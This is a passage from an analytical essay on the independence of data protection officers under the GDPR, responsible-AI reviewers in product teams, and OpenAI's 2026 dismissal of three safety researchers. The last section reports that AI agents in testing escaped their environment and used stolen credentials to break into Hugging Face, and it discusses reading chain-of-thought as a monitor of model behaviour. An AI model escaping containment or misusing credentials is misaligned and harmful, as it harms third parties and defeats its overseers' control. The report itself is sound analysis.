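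In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), where the regulator wanted the officer removed, the CJEU explained that an officer has a conflict of interests if another role requires them to decide why and how the organisation processes personal data, because they would then be reviewing their own decisions. It left the German court to determine whether chairing the works council had that effect. The CJEU again allowed countries to require just cause for dismissal, but not if this kept an officer in post whose conflict prevented them from acting independently. This limit matters because strong job security can also protect a reviewer who is not independent.

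### What an employer may still do

Employers still have considerable freedom. They can remove an officer who is incompetent, neglects the job or has a conflict of interests. Where national law adds no protection beyond the GDPR, they can also dismiss an officer in a genuine restructuring. They can hire an outside firm as their officer, share an officer with other companies, or give the officer other work that doesn't conflict with the role. They can reject the officer's advice after reading it.

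The employer also chooses the officer. The GDPR requires the officer to have expertise, but nothing in Article 38 stops a company from choosing the more agreeable of two experts. An outside officer who wants their contract renewed has much the same incentive to be lenient as the pollution auditors in Gujarat, whom the plants chose and paid.

### Proving why someone was penalised

LH won in the lower courts without having to show that Leistritz disliked her advice. Under the GDPR alone, she would have had to link her dismissal to her work as data protection officer, and the judgment mentions no dispute over data protection.

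Any law that bans retaliation has this problem, including California's protection for AI safety staff. Employers rarely write down that they are punishing someone, and they hold most of the relevant emails and meeting notes. Their official reason may also be partly true. An officer who takes three weeks over a review may be careful or slow, and a manager can sincerely see caution as poor performance. A company may also really need to cut ten jobs, and a manager may add the officer to the list because of an argument last month.

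Individual officers can struggle to prove retaliation even when it is common, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 officers raise a serious objection in one year. Twenty would have lost their jobs in restructurings anyway, and employers dismiss another 15 for objecting but blame restructuring. Retaliation has increased dismissals by 75%, but it explains only 15 of the 35, or 43%. If each officer can prove only that the dismissal followed an objection, a court that requires them to show that retaliation is more likely than not should reject all 35 claims.

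Germany's just-cause rule would protect all 35, as long as the courts did not accept restructuring as just cause. Protecting the 20 whom nobody was punishing would burden their employers. Some German legal scholars argued that the rule put economic pressure on companies to keep an officer for a long time. The rule could also make companies more careful to appoint somebody who won't cause trouble.

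A less drastic rule would shift the burden of proof. Once an officer had shown that they raised an objection and then suffered a penalty, the employer would have to prove that it would have made the same decision anyway. This seems fairer than asking the officer to prove a manager's motive, because the employer has the documents.

Officers can help themselves by putting their advice in writing and dating it. The EDPB recommends that they be able to collect evidence of interference, and suggests that organisations set out the conditions of the job in an engagement letter. These measures would help most with a sudden dismissal and less with a slightly smaller pay rise, which the German just-cause rule doesn't cover.

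### What officers and organisations reported

In 2023, 25 data protection authorities investigated the position of officers, mostly using a shared questionnaire. They contacted 61,962 organisations and officers and received 17,490 replies, 15,108 from organisations and 2,382 from officers. About 35% of the organisations replied, compared with 12% of the officers. One authority handled 10,257 of the replies. To stop one country from dominating the results, the EDPB mostly reported the average or median of the national percentages.

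Organisations gave more favourable answers than officers did:

| Average of national results | Organisations' answers | Officers' answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The organisation has a written description of the officer's tasks | 86.4% | 71.4% |
| The officer always has enough information | 54.7% | 39.5% |
| The organisation follows the officer's opinions "very well" | 60.7% | 47.3% |
| The organisation involves the officer in data protection issues 100% of the time | 27.9% | 20.8% |

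Organisations probably described themselves somewhat too favourably, but most authorities surveyed either organisations or officers, not both, so some of the gap may reflect differences between countries.

An average of 91% of respondents considered the officer's resources sufficient where authorities surveyed only private organisations, compared with 66% where they surveyed only public bodies. In the median country, fewer than half of officers worked full time in the role, and fewer than half of those with a budget managed it themselves. One authority warned that officers who don't control their budget may hesitate to criticise the organisation for fear of cuts.

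In the median country, 13.8% of respondents said that the officer received instructions on how to do the job, which Article 38 forbids. In eight countries, the figure was above 20%. Officers most commonly reported to top management once or twice a year, but on average 17% of respondents said that the organisation expected no such reports, and in four countries at least 30% said so.

Some officers' duties seem hard to reconcile with the X-FAB ruling. On average, 21% of respondents said the officer made decisions about processing personal data, and 36% said the officer drafted or carried out impact assessments. An officer who helps write an assessment can still review it fairly, but is less likely to notice what it left out.

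Few respondents reported dismissals or penalties, with figures ranging from 0% to 4.35%. The highest figure came from the EU's own institutions, which have a separate law with similar protections. That was three of 69 respondents, according to *Results of the Survey on the designation and position* (2024) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees those institutions.

These figures probably understate retaliation, because most replies came from organisations, which would have had to admit breaking the law to report it. Officers who had lost the job would also usually not have been there to fill in the questionnaire. Low figures would also result if the ban deterred employers, or if officers seldom said anything that employers wanted to punish, and the survey can't distinguish between these two explanations.

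In its press release on *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), the European Data Protection Board called the results "encouraging" but acknowledged that too many officers lacked what they needed. That assessment is reasonable for resources and consultation, but the survey had no question about whether officers had kept an objection to themselves.

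### Pressure that involves no penalty

The privacy campaign group noyb asked about pressure more directly in its *DPO survey* (2024) of more than 1,000 data protection professionals. Of the respondents, 46% said sales and marketing staff actively pressed them to limit compliance, and 32% felt such pressure from senior managers. More than half (56%) had difficulty convincing the marketing department to make improvements, compared with 38.5% for senior management.

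If these answers are roughly right, pressure is far more common than dismissal or formal penalties. A marketing team can make an officer's week unpleasant without the employer doing anything a court would recognise as a penalty. Direct access to the board helps only if the officer is willing to use it against people they must keep working with.

A later survey suggests that officers' advice often comes too late to matter. In July 2025, noyb received 1,190 responses and analysed 510. Its *Evidence-Based GDPR Optimisation* (2026) reports that 82% of professionals at organisations that decide how to use personal data thought current risk assessments led to a predefined outcome. This figure doesn't measure how many assessments are worthless, because the outcome may be obvious when a project is harmless. But if a company has already decided to launch, it can consult the officer, record the advice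 and change nothing.

Both surveys warrant some caution because the group brings legal complaints against companies. It recruited for the 2025 survey through its own newsletter and social media, which probably attracted people who share its concerns. Respondents to the later survey also reported impossibly long hours, but that error matters less for a question about risk assessments.

Leaving an officer out of meetings or giving them too few resources can break the law even when it isn't a penalty, because Article 38 also requires organisations to involve officers promptly and resource them adequately. Breaches of these duties are easier to prove than breaches of the ban on penalties because nobody has to show a motive. For example, an inspector can compare the date of a contract with the date the company first consulted its officer. Authorities can fine organisations up to €10 million or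 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on officers.

Enforcement has been uneven. Before the 2023 investigation, ten of the 25 authorities had taken action over the rules on data protection officers. The Belgian authority had issued eight decisions, on matters including independence, support and reporting to top management, and the Polish authority had fined an organisation partly for not involving its officer. The Dutch authority had mostly treated an officer's poor position as an aggravating factor in cases about other matters. Some countries don't let their authority fine public bodies, even though officers in public bodies seem more likely to lack resources.

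The EDPB recommended more enforcement and much more guidance. In noyb's earlier survey, 46% of professionals said that the board's guidelines were not influential, while 67% said that a fine against their own company would persuade its decision makers to comply better. A published fine for breaking the rules on involving officers early might therefore help them more than further guidelines.

An organisation can still reject an officer's advice without that in itself being unlawful, and in the median country only 35% of respondents said that the organisation always recorded its reasons for doing so. Requiring written reasons would be an easy improvement. It would give the officer something to show a regulator, and would make managers think about how the decision would look if the data later leaked.

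### Plans to narrow the rules

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extensive changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package (summarised by the law firm William Fry, 2025). Germany wanted to go further, and in March 2026 it called for allowing small and medium-sized companies and low-risk data processing to be excluded from the GDPR (Council of the EU, *DE's comments on GDPR/P2B*, 2026). Article 38 would no longer protect data protection officers at companies excluded from the GDPR.

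At the time of the Leistritz case, German law required companies to appoint an officer if at least ten of their staff regularly handled personal data by computer, even if the GDPR did not. On 4 December 2025, the chancellor and the leaders of the German states agreed to abolish the national duty for private companies and rely on the GDPR's own criteria. BvD (2025), the professional association of German data protection officers, objected that companies would keep all their other data protection duties and have to pay lawyers for advice instead. Its members' jobs are at stake, but it is right that the other duties would remain. The national duty was still under debate in April 2026, when BvD (2026) again defended it.

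The change would also weaken protection from dismissal, because the German just-cause rule applies only where a company must have an officer. A company that kept an officer voluntarily could dismiss them in a restructuring unless they proved that the real reason was their work. If Leistritz had to appoint an officer only because German law required it, the change would have removed the protection that won LH her case.

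## Responsible-AI staff in product teams

Responsible-AI staff do similar work to data protection officers, but their employers mostly decide for themselves whether to have such staff and when product teams must consult them. They look for ways an AI product could harm people, such as by working badly for speakers of some languages, giving dangerous medical advice, or helping someone harass a former partner. Some have "responsible AI" or "AI ethics" in their job titles, while others work in trust and safety, the department that deals with abuse on a company's platforms.

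Most responsible-AI staff in product teams can't stop a launch. A product manager usually makes that decision, and also decides what the product should do, finds the people and money to build it, and has to meet the release date. A reviewer therefore has to persuade one product manager after another. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) quotes a worker whose team had its own engineers and designers but "no actual responsibility for any product", so it had to look for products to work on.

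### One launch from design to release

In a hypothetical case, a job-search site wants to use AI to summarize each applicant for employers. A reviewer worries that the summaries will draw attention to career breaks and discourage employers from hiring parents. How much work it takes to fix this depends mostly on when the reviewer hears about the feature.

| Invented timetable | What the reviewer can ask for | Cost to the product team |
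| --- | --- | --- |
| Week 1: design | Leave career breaks out of the summaries | One more line in the plan |
| Week 6: collecting data and training | Rewrite the examples the model learns from | Some money and perhaps two weeks |
| Week 12: testing | Compare summaries of similar applicants with and without breaks, and retrain the model if they differ | A missed launch date |
| Week 15: just before release | Block phrases such as "career break" | An afternoon, but the model may hint at the gap in other words |
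| After release | Repair or withdraw the feature | Angry customers and bad publicity |

The objection is cheap in week 1 and very expensive in week 12. By week 15, the reviewer can probably get only a patch.

Companies with a formal process spread the review over several of these stages. Ahlawat and colleagues found that product teams at such companies had to document risks and test results, and that named reviewers approved each stage. Responsible-AI staff insisted on essential changes before release and scheduled those that would take longer for later versions.

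Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) report in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* that reviewers could shape a product if they saw it during design, but that product teams often consulted them only after training the model. Gabriel, an interviewee (all names are pseudonyms), thought that most of the resulting anger would disappear if teams consulted reviewers earlier.

Reviewers adapt to being brought in late. One of Ahlawat's participants focused on fixes a team could still make at the end, and spent less time recommending thorough ones such as collecting new data. This is a mild form of withheld objection, because the reviewer knows of a better remedy and doesn't press for it. Another company introduced a list of blocked words before some public demonstrations, and the list broke other systems.

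Reviewers may get more power after something goes wrong. Ahlawat's participants said that in a public crisis they could change a product more or less as they saw fit. But the company already knew about some of the problems that made the news after a release and had not made them a priority, so better detection would not have prevented those.

### What three sets of interviews found

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), by Rakova, Yang and colleagues, is the earliest of three interview studies. It draws on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, some of them recruited through earlier participants' recommendations. Fourteen worked only on responsible AI, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance evaluations. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had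 investigated possible bias in models that were about to launch.

Most of the organisations that Rakova and colleagues studied acted only under outside pressure, so staff learned to ask in meetings what would happen if the news outlet ProPublica found out. One data scientist who volunteered had seen ethical concerns, but more senior people made the decisions and "weren't open for scrutinization". Some interviewees had left their employers by October 2020, but the researchers don't say why.

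Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed how an imaginary AI company should be organised. Several groups wanted people at many levels to be able to veto an AI system, with no one able to overrule them. This would give reviewers stop authority, but a company is unlikely to let any employee end any project for good. A narrower veto, limited to harms that everyone had agreed in advance were unacceptable, seems more realistic.

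Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former AI ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. Four of the 25 worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. The ethics workers generally found product teams friendly and willing to help in principle. But leaders had given the ethics workers little authority, so they depended on charm and personal contacts. Ayesha, who had worked at several companies, described having to message engineers for help without messaging them too often. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, tried to find out who had the most influence in a team before presenting his results.

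The same flaw might therefore get fixed in one product and ignored in another, depending on who knew whom. Some teams never met a reviewer. Siva, a director at a large company, told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, although academics had publicly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large firms. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. Six replies are very weak evidence, but they suggest that teams can bypass a reviewer without hostility, because they don't know the reviewer exists.

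Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people from eight companies between February and July 2023. They excluded people who did only research, because they wanted to know whether the work changed products. Participants could describe in detail how they identified and measured problems, but often knew little about what product teams then decided. One, who had helped add a fairness measure to the company's system for testing new features, said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

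Product teams were more willing to act if a problem might break a law, made the product worse for many users or had become a public crisis. For a fairness problem with no legal risk and a real downside for the product, one participant in the study said, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

Ali and colleagues identify three main obstacles: launch schedules, performance metrics and constant reorganisation. Each of them makes objecting a personal risk.

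Leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations. A fairness review needs time, staff and sometimes a new dataset, and if nobody has budgeted for these, the reviewer has to ask the product manager to pay for them from the project's budget. The product manager can refuse politely. Sam, an interviewee who had worked at a large company, said that nobody was antagonistic and that there was just "this pressure to get this thing out". Several interviewees described a problem whose proper solution was not to use AI for the feature at all, which is presumably the hardest thing to tell a team whose job is to launch it.

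Metrics cause problems because they measure what a product gains but not the harm a reviewer prevents. Many companies have a "North Star" metric, a number such as monthly users that every team is supposed to raise. James, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, had to find evidence that leaving a feature alone would lose the company more money than slowing the feature down, but he never saw strong enough evidence.

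In a hypothetical case, fixing a feature would cost $200,000 in lost revenue this quarter, and leaving it alone would carry a 5% risk of a $10 million scandal. The expected cost of the scandal is $500,000, so the company should pay for the fix. But 19 times out of 20, a team that skips the fix will have better figures than one that pays for it, and its manager will look more capable. The $500,000 also excludes any harm to users that the company doesn't have to pay for.

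A chief executive might help by making fairness part of the North Star metrics, which Dave had heard would change everything. But engineers who received fairness tools already asked him and his peers what score they had to reach, and there was often no good answer. Some of Rakova's interviewees considered misleading metrics a greater threat than having none.

Reorganisations separate reviewers from the contacts they rely on. Technology companies often rearrange their teams to change direction quickly, and one intern, James, had three bosses in three months. An engineer can still write code after moving to a new team, but a reviewer with no formal authority loses much of their influence when the product manager who trusted them leaves. The reviewer also may not find out what previous reviewers tried.

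In these conditions, an objection looks like one person's decision to cause a delay. Sam said being loud about "putting more brakes on it was a risky thing to do", because it was not built into the process. Promotions went to people who met launch dates and improved the metrics. Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected that he would find a serious problem just before or after a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. He also thought the people who had to deliver such news were often too junior for it.

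Many interviewees said the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups. Ayesha, a Black woman, said this was because people who have experienced discrimination often care more about this work and feel they have to speak up, and because the reactions can be harsher. Some of the pushback she received reminded her of white supremacist threads on Reddit, and she felt she had to answer it diplomatically. Many interviewees also mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 was widely reported.

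Either reason alone would make the risk unequal. If one reviewer raises twice as many concerns as another, and each concern is equally likely to damage a career, the first reviewer runs roughly twice the risk even if managers treat both identically. Ali and colleagues didn't compare promotions or dismissals, so we can't tell from the interviews how large the difference is. The interviews do suggest that protecting people from discrimination would solve only part of the problem, because the company would still rely on the same few people to object.

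### Tactics that may become beliefs

Kate, who had worked in AI ethics at several companies, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to a product team. Instead, she offered to help the team make a better product, because everyone could support that. This tactic seems sensible, since a fair summary helps an applicant just as much whatever the reviewer called the problem.

However, it works only for problems that make the product worse for many people. One engineer wanted to promote better local content for civic engagement, but the product team resisted because such a "little sliver of content" would not improve its main metrics. Ahlawat and colleagues found that reviewers made compromises, and sometimes asked for less because they expected a refusal. This is fairly direct evidence of withheld objections, although the paper doesn't cover how many requests reviewers dropped or how serious the problems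 were.

Other participants sincerely equated ethical AI with a consistent, accurate product. They may be right about most of the problems they see, but it would be capture if years of arguing in the product team's terms had persuaded them. Several also thought that their job was to supply information and that product managers should make the decisions. One was frustrated when product teams gave up safeguards to move faster, but still believed that "ultimately this is the right way for it to be done". This view is reasonable, since a product manager also has to consider cost and usefulness, but it is also comfortable for someone who has no power to decide. A researcher would need to have asked the same people before they started the job to tell whether it had changed their views.

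### Product managers who fear looking like troublemakers

Product managers feel some of the same pressure as the reviewers who try to persuade them. *Responsible Generative AI Use by Product Managers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 25 US product managers and a survey of about 300 people in product-related jobs in several countries. Survey respondents rated how strongly they agreed that each possible obstacle to using AI responsibly was a challenge, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 as neutral.

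| Obstacle | Average rating among people who reported this problem | Average among the rest | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concern about a "troublemaker" label | Unclear expectations: 2.87 | 2.54 | 0.056 |
| Discomfort raising issues | Unclear expectations: 3.23 | 2.85 | 0.023 |
| Discomfort raising issues | Lack of incentives: 3.13 | 2.79 | 0.012 |
| Business pressure | Lack of incentives: 4.03 | 3.43 | Under 0.001 |

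The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two groups did not really differ. For the fear of being labelled a troublemaker, it is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the link with unclear expectations is uncertain. Both averages are below neutral, so the typical respondent did not consider the label a problem, though a minority probably did. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 29% of people with unclear expectations and 19% of the rest would have chosen 4 or 5.

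People who worried more about the label were also much less comfortable raising issues, with a correlation of 0.61, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of that may come from people who tend to agree with every item on a list. Those who feared the label also had slightly more suggestions for their supervisors about using AI responsibly. This would fit with worried employees keeping good ideas to themselves, but the correlation was only 0.12, too weak to rely on.

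Few of the survey respondents were reviewers. About half were product managers, nearly a quarter worked in product marketing, and only a fifth in IT. The results matter here because reviewers need product managers as allies. Only 19% of respondents reported clear incentives to use AI responsibly, and one interviewee, Jae, said promotions were "very tied to shipping stuff". When Smith and colleagues asked interviewees what they had done to use AI responsibly, almost all described small steps, such as checking a model's output or keeping private data out of it, rather than bold ones such as delaying a product.

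One interviewee, Peter, trusted that colleagues elsewhere had already approved the tools he used, and admitted that this might be "a cop-out". A reviewer without the authority to stop a project counts on the product manager to act, so each can sincerely believe that the other is dealing with the problem.

People whose leaders had expressed commitment to responsible AI were 2.38 times as likely to test for bias. Companies with committed leaders may also be richer or face stricter laws, so the leaders' statements may not be the cause. *The playbook for responsible generative AI development and use* (Smith, 2025) advises companies to change their incentives and advises product managers to mention responsible decisions in their performance reviews. Mentioning them should work for small steps, but reporting a month's delay to a launch is much riskier unless the manager reading the review already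 agrees with the decision.

### Layoffs and the move into compliance

These studies describe a job that was changing quickly. Rakova and colleagues did their interviews three years before ChatGPT. Ahlawat and colleagues did theirs in 2023, when companies were hurrying to add generative AI to their products while laying off staff. Several participants lost their jobs before the study began or after their interviews. One described a company that laid off a senior AI ethics employee and informally asked a volunteer to continue some of the work. Another said that executives could wipe out a team's work "overnight".

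Layoffs affect the reviewers who remain even if nobody was laid off for raising objections. A team that leaders regard as optional has a reason to pick projects that please those leaders. Ahlawat's participants said that economic pressure had made their teams less ambitious and that some product teams had stopped working with them.

Some of the work has also moved towards legal compliance. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* reports that companies too often put responsible AI in compliance, privacy or risk departments. It discusses events of 2024 and draws on interviews with more than 20 AI leaders, ethics officers and executives. One lead said, "We're consulted only after the product is built, not while it's being designed." In 2023, some of Ahlawat's participants had already complained that legal work had displaced projects on explaining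 AI decisions and giving users more control.

The move has advantages for reviewers, though. A compliance department usually doesn't answer to the product manager, and it can cite the law. One of Ahlawat's participants said that if a single lawyer called something a legal requirement, that would override any amount of executive disagreement. A reviewer in compliance may therefore win more arguments about legal risks, but hear about the product later and have little to say about lawful harm.

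Newer research does not suggest that the old problems have gone away. A 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, covering studies up to August 2025, found that companies were increasingly adopting responsible-AI toolkits, guidelines, documentation and policies, but that these often did not fit particular products, industries or stages of development. Neither the review nor the newer interviews include a count of closed teams, so it is unclear whether the 2023 layoffs were the low point. Job security is still a reasonable worry, since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, though they and the company disagree about why.

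### Where to put the reviewers

A company can put its reviewers in one central team, embed each of them in a product team, or create a hub, where reviewers work beside product teams but a central group manages and rates them. None of these studies measured which design catches the most problems, but they give some idea of how each fails.

A central team can focus on the riskiest launches and build tools that everyone uses. Its members can also discuss their doubts with each other. But the team has to find out what product teams are planning, and some of Ahlawat's participants learned of release dates late because the company kept the dates secret. A small team also can't examine everything, and Siva gave this as the reason for never consulting one.

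Embedded reviewers hear about a feature while it is still easy to change. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes several companies that assigned a responsible-AI lead to each high-impact project, and a financial firm whose staff raised ethical concerns earlier as a result. Leaders gave these accounts of their own programmes, so they are probably somewhat flattering. An embedded reviewer may work alone and get their performance rating from the product manager whose launch they question. A company with 12 product teams and four embedded reviewers would also leave eight teams without one.

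The hub looks like the best compromise for a large company. With the same four people, the company could place two in the riskiest teams and keep two to review everything else. This arrangement resembles Hopkins's proposal for industrial safety specialists. It would also reduce the damage from reorganisations, because a reviewer whose product team disappeared would keep the same manager and colleagues. It would not protect reviewers from layoffs, and might make it easier for a company to cut all of them at once.

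A hub also needs rules about when its members join a project and what they can see. One scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues that their team had tried embedding people in several projects, but at different stages and with different access and resources. Other teams assigned a contact person to each product team or agreed on shared performance targets. A shared target gives the product team a reason to cooperate, but a reviewer who shares responsibility for a launch date may become less willing to delay it.

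### Mandatory review and box-ticking

A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies where every product team had to assess its product's possible effects at the start. If the assessment showed a "sensitive use", a committee had to review and approve it. Interviewees mostly liked this process. Ali and colleagues argue that formal processes raise the minimum standard and make outcomes depend less on personal relationships.

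There is a strong case for compulsory review if the main problems are that product teams bypass reviewers and that reviewers take a personal risk when they object. A product manager can't forget to consult a reviewer if the release system requires it. The reviewer also no longer has to volunteer an objection, because the company has asked for an opinion. Some of Ahlawat's participants made reviews optional at first and compulsory later, with leaders' support, which gave product teams time to get used to them.

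People may fill in the form and launch anyway. Ahlawat and colleagues point to research on privacy, where companies produced extensive documents and procedures that did little to protect anyone. A compliance officer told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that the company had "just a checklist" and no independent verification. Another company had well-defined guidelines and release procedures, but when it brought in an applied scientist's team three months before a major launch, the team was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

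That example shows that a mandatory review can be empty, but the launch would probably not have been safer without one. Ali's interviewees had mixed feelings about checklists. They said a checklist might not fix anything by itself, but it could bring a product to the attention of an expert, who could then have a proper conversation with the team. This depends on having enough experts, because two people who receive 200 forms a month will approve them quickly instead of talking to each team.

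A few additions would make box-ticking harder. A company could hold the first review before setting a launch date. It could also require product managers who reject a recommendation to give written reasons to someone more senior, and have someone outside the product team check a random sample of completed forms against the products. At one health analytics company, teams must complete an ethics checklist before any AI model goes into use, and the checklist is part of the same software process as the company's automated tests. This makes the step hard to skip, but an automated system can usually confirm only that someone answered a question, not that the answer is true.

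### Who agreed to be interviewed

All three interview studies relied on people who were willing to talk. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy, and four of the 25 refused to be recorded. The people under the most pressure may therefore be missing, which would make the job look safer than it is. But people with a grievance also have more reason to agree to an interview than people whose product teams listen to them, which would make the job look worse, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

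Some people may also have taken part in more than one of the studies, because the field was small and every study found participants partly through recommendations or personal networks. The studies kept participants anonymous, so readers can't check for overlap. The studies' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among 77 separate people would be.

The interviews also mostly give the reviewers' side. Reviewers described product managers who ignored good advice, and some of those managers would probably describe vague warnings that arrived a week before launch. Both accounts could be right, because a reviewer who first sees a product that late has little time to be specific. Interviews alone can't establish how often the reviewer was right.

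Companies have much better evidence in their own records. They could count the concerns reviewers raised at each stage, then check what the product team changed and which problems users later reported. They could also run an experiment. James complained that technology firms constantly test small changes to their staff and structure, as they do with their products. Such a firm could review a randomly chosen half of its new features in the first week and the rest on the usual schedule, then have outsiders who don't know which features were reviewed early look for problems in the finished products.

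## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on the safety of its AI models. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The three say this was a pretext, and that OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, but either way the dismissals could make other reviewers more cautious.

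### From the Hugging Face attack to the dismissals

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, to investigate.

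NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI let researchers from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examine internal records. METR released its report in late August. The investigators called their work "brief", and many people in AI safety wanted outsiders to have more access. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would expand that access.

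OpenAI was also dealing with a leak. On 1 September, The Information published an article about security concerns over a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model, involving monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. Safety researchers often check a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. If a new design makes that reasoning less informative, they lose one of their main ways of catching bad behaviour. Korbak, Balesni and Wang had started an industry position paper on this problem before they joined OpenAI, but they deny leaking anything to The Information.

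The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. In its first statement, OpenAI said the employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, 2026). *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2026) mentioned reports that some of the information might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

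On 8 October, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. OpenAI replied publicly the next day.

### The two accounts

Each researcher reports a different reason for the dismissal:

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | Studied monitorability and was METR's technical contact for the investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he made every effort to follow the policies of the time |
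| Balesni | Tested models for unintended behaviour and worked with other companies on keeping models monitorable | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He shared no intellectual property, removed sensitive details and checked in with his managers |
| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and IT failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |

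Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said OpenAI gave him no details of what he had done wrong and put nothing in writing.

In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI said its investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that the researchers had violated policies more than once. It also said the breach of trust went "beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026). OpenAI denied that it had fired them over safety concerns or for speaking out. In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the researchers'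 recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

Neither side disputes that OpenAI invited METR to investigate, that Korbak's role required him to talk to METR, or that Wang opened an email that wasn't meant for her. Both sides also say they want models to stay monitorable and outside evaluators to have access.

OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason for the firings and whether the researchers broke any rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers write that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company can have clear rules about confidential documents in general but no settled rule about what to tell an investigator it has just let in.

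OpenAI has not disclosed what information the researchers mishandled, which policies they broke, whether it warned them first, or how it treated other employees who did similar things. Korbak and colleagues mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them. OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which seems to imply that this work was part of the problem. But according to Forlini, the company did not link the firings to communication with METR.

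OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish the details. Describing leaked information can spread it further, and accusing named people in public can lead to a lawsuit. If Korbak's account is correct, OpenAI also refused to give him the details in private, which these reasons don't fully explain.

The researchers haven't proved their case either. In their letter, they don't identify a particular warning that OpenAI wanted to suppress, and they say they understood that senior people supported Balesni's work with other companies. They also have an obvious interest in describing their conduct favourably.

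The timing fits both accounts. A company looking for leaks after the Astra article would naturally examine people who knew about monitorability and often spoke to outsiders, but it might also single out the same people because it was annoyed with them.

A reviewer who works with outsiders is more likely to break even a fair rule about sharing information. A researcher who sends 200 messages a year to an outside evaluator, with a 1% chance of including something improper in each, will make about two mistakes a year on average, while an engineer who never writes to outsiders will make none. An employer could therefore find a real violation whether it wanted to remove the researcher or was simply enforcing its rules.

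### Earlier complaints by OpenAI staff

Colleagues who had to guess why OpenAI fired the researchers could also consider the earlier departures of safety staff. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the few months up to August 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, said safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products".

In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that about half of the signers stayed anonymous. The signers asked AI companies not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with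 relevant expertise.

They complained partly that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. VentureBeat reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, said publicly that he had given up his vested equity so that he could criticise the company. Vested equity is a stake in the company that an employee has already earned, so speaking freely could be expensive even for someone who had already left. OpenAI said in May 2024 that it would drop the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit agreements.

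The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 resembles the 2026 case more closely. By his account, which thezvi covered in *OpenAI #8*, OpenAI objected to his sharing a safety document with outside researchers. OpenAI denied that the concerns he had raised internally led to his departure. Early in 2026, OpenAI also fired a safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The radio station KFGO, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the accusation "absolutely false".

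These cases make the researchers' suspicion understandable but are weak evidence about what happened to them. OpenAI employs thousands of people and will sometimes have good reason to fire one who works on safety. The cases that become news are also the ones where somebody objected.

### How a dismissal can silence colleagues

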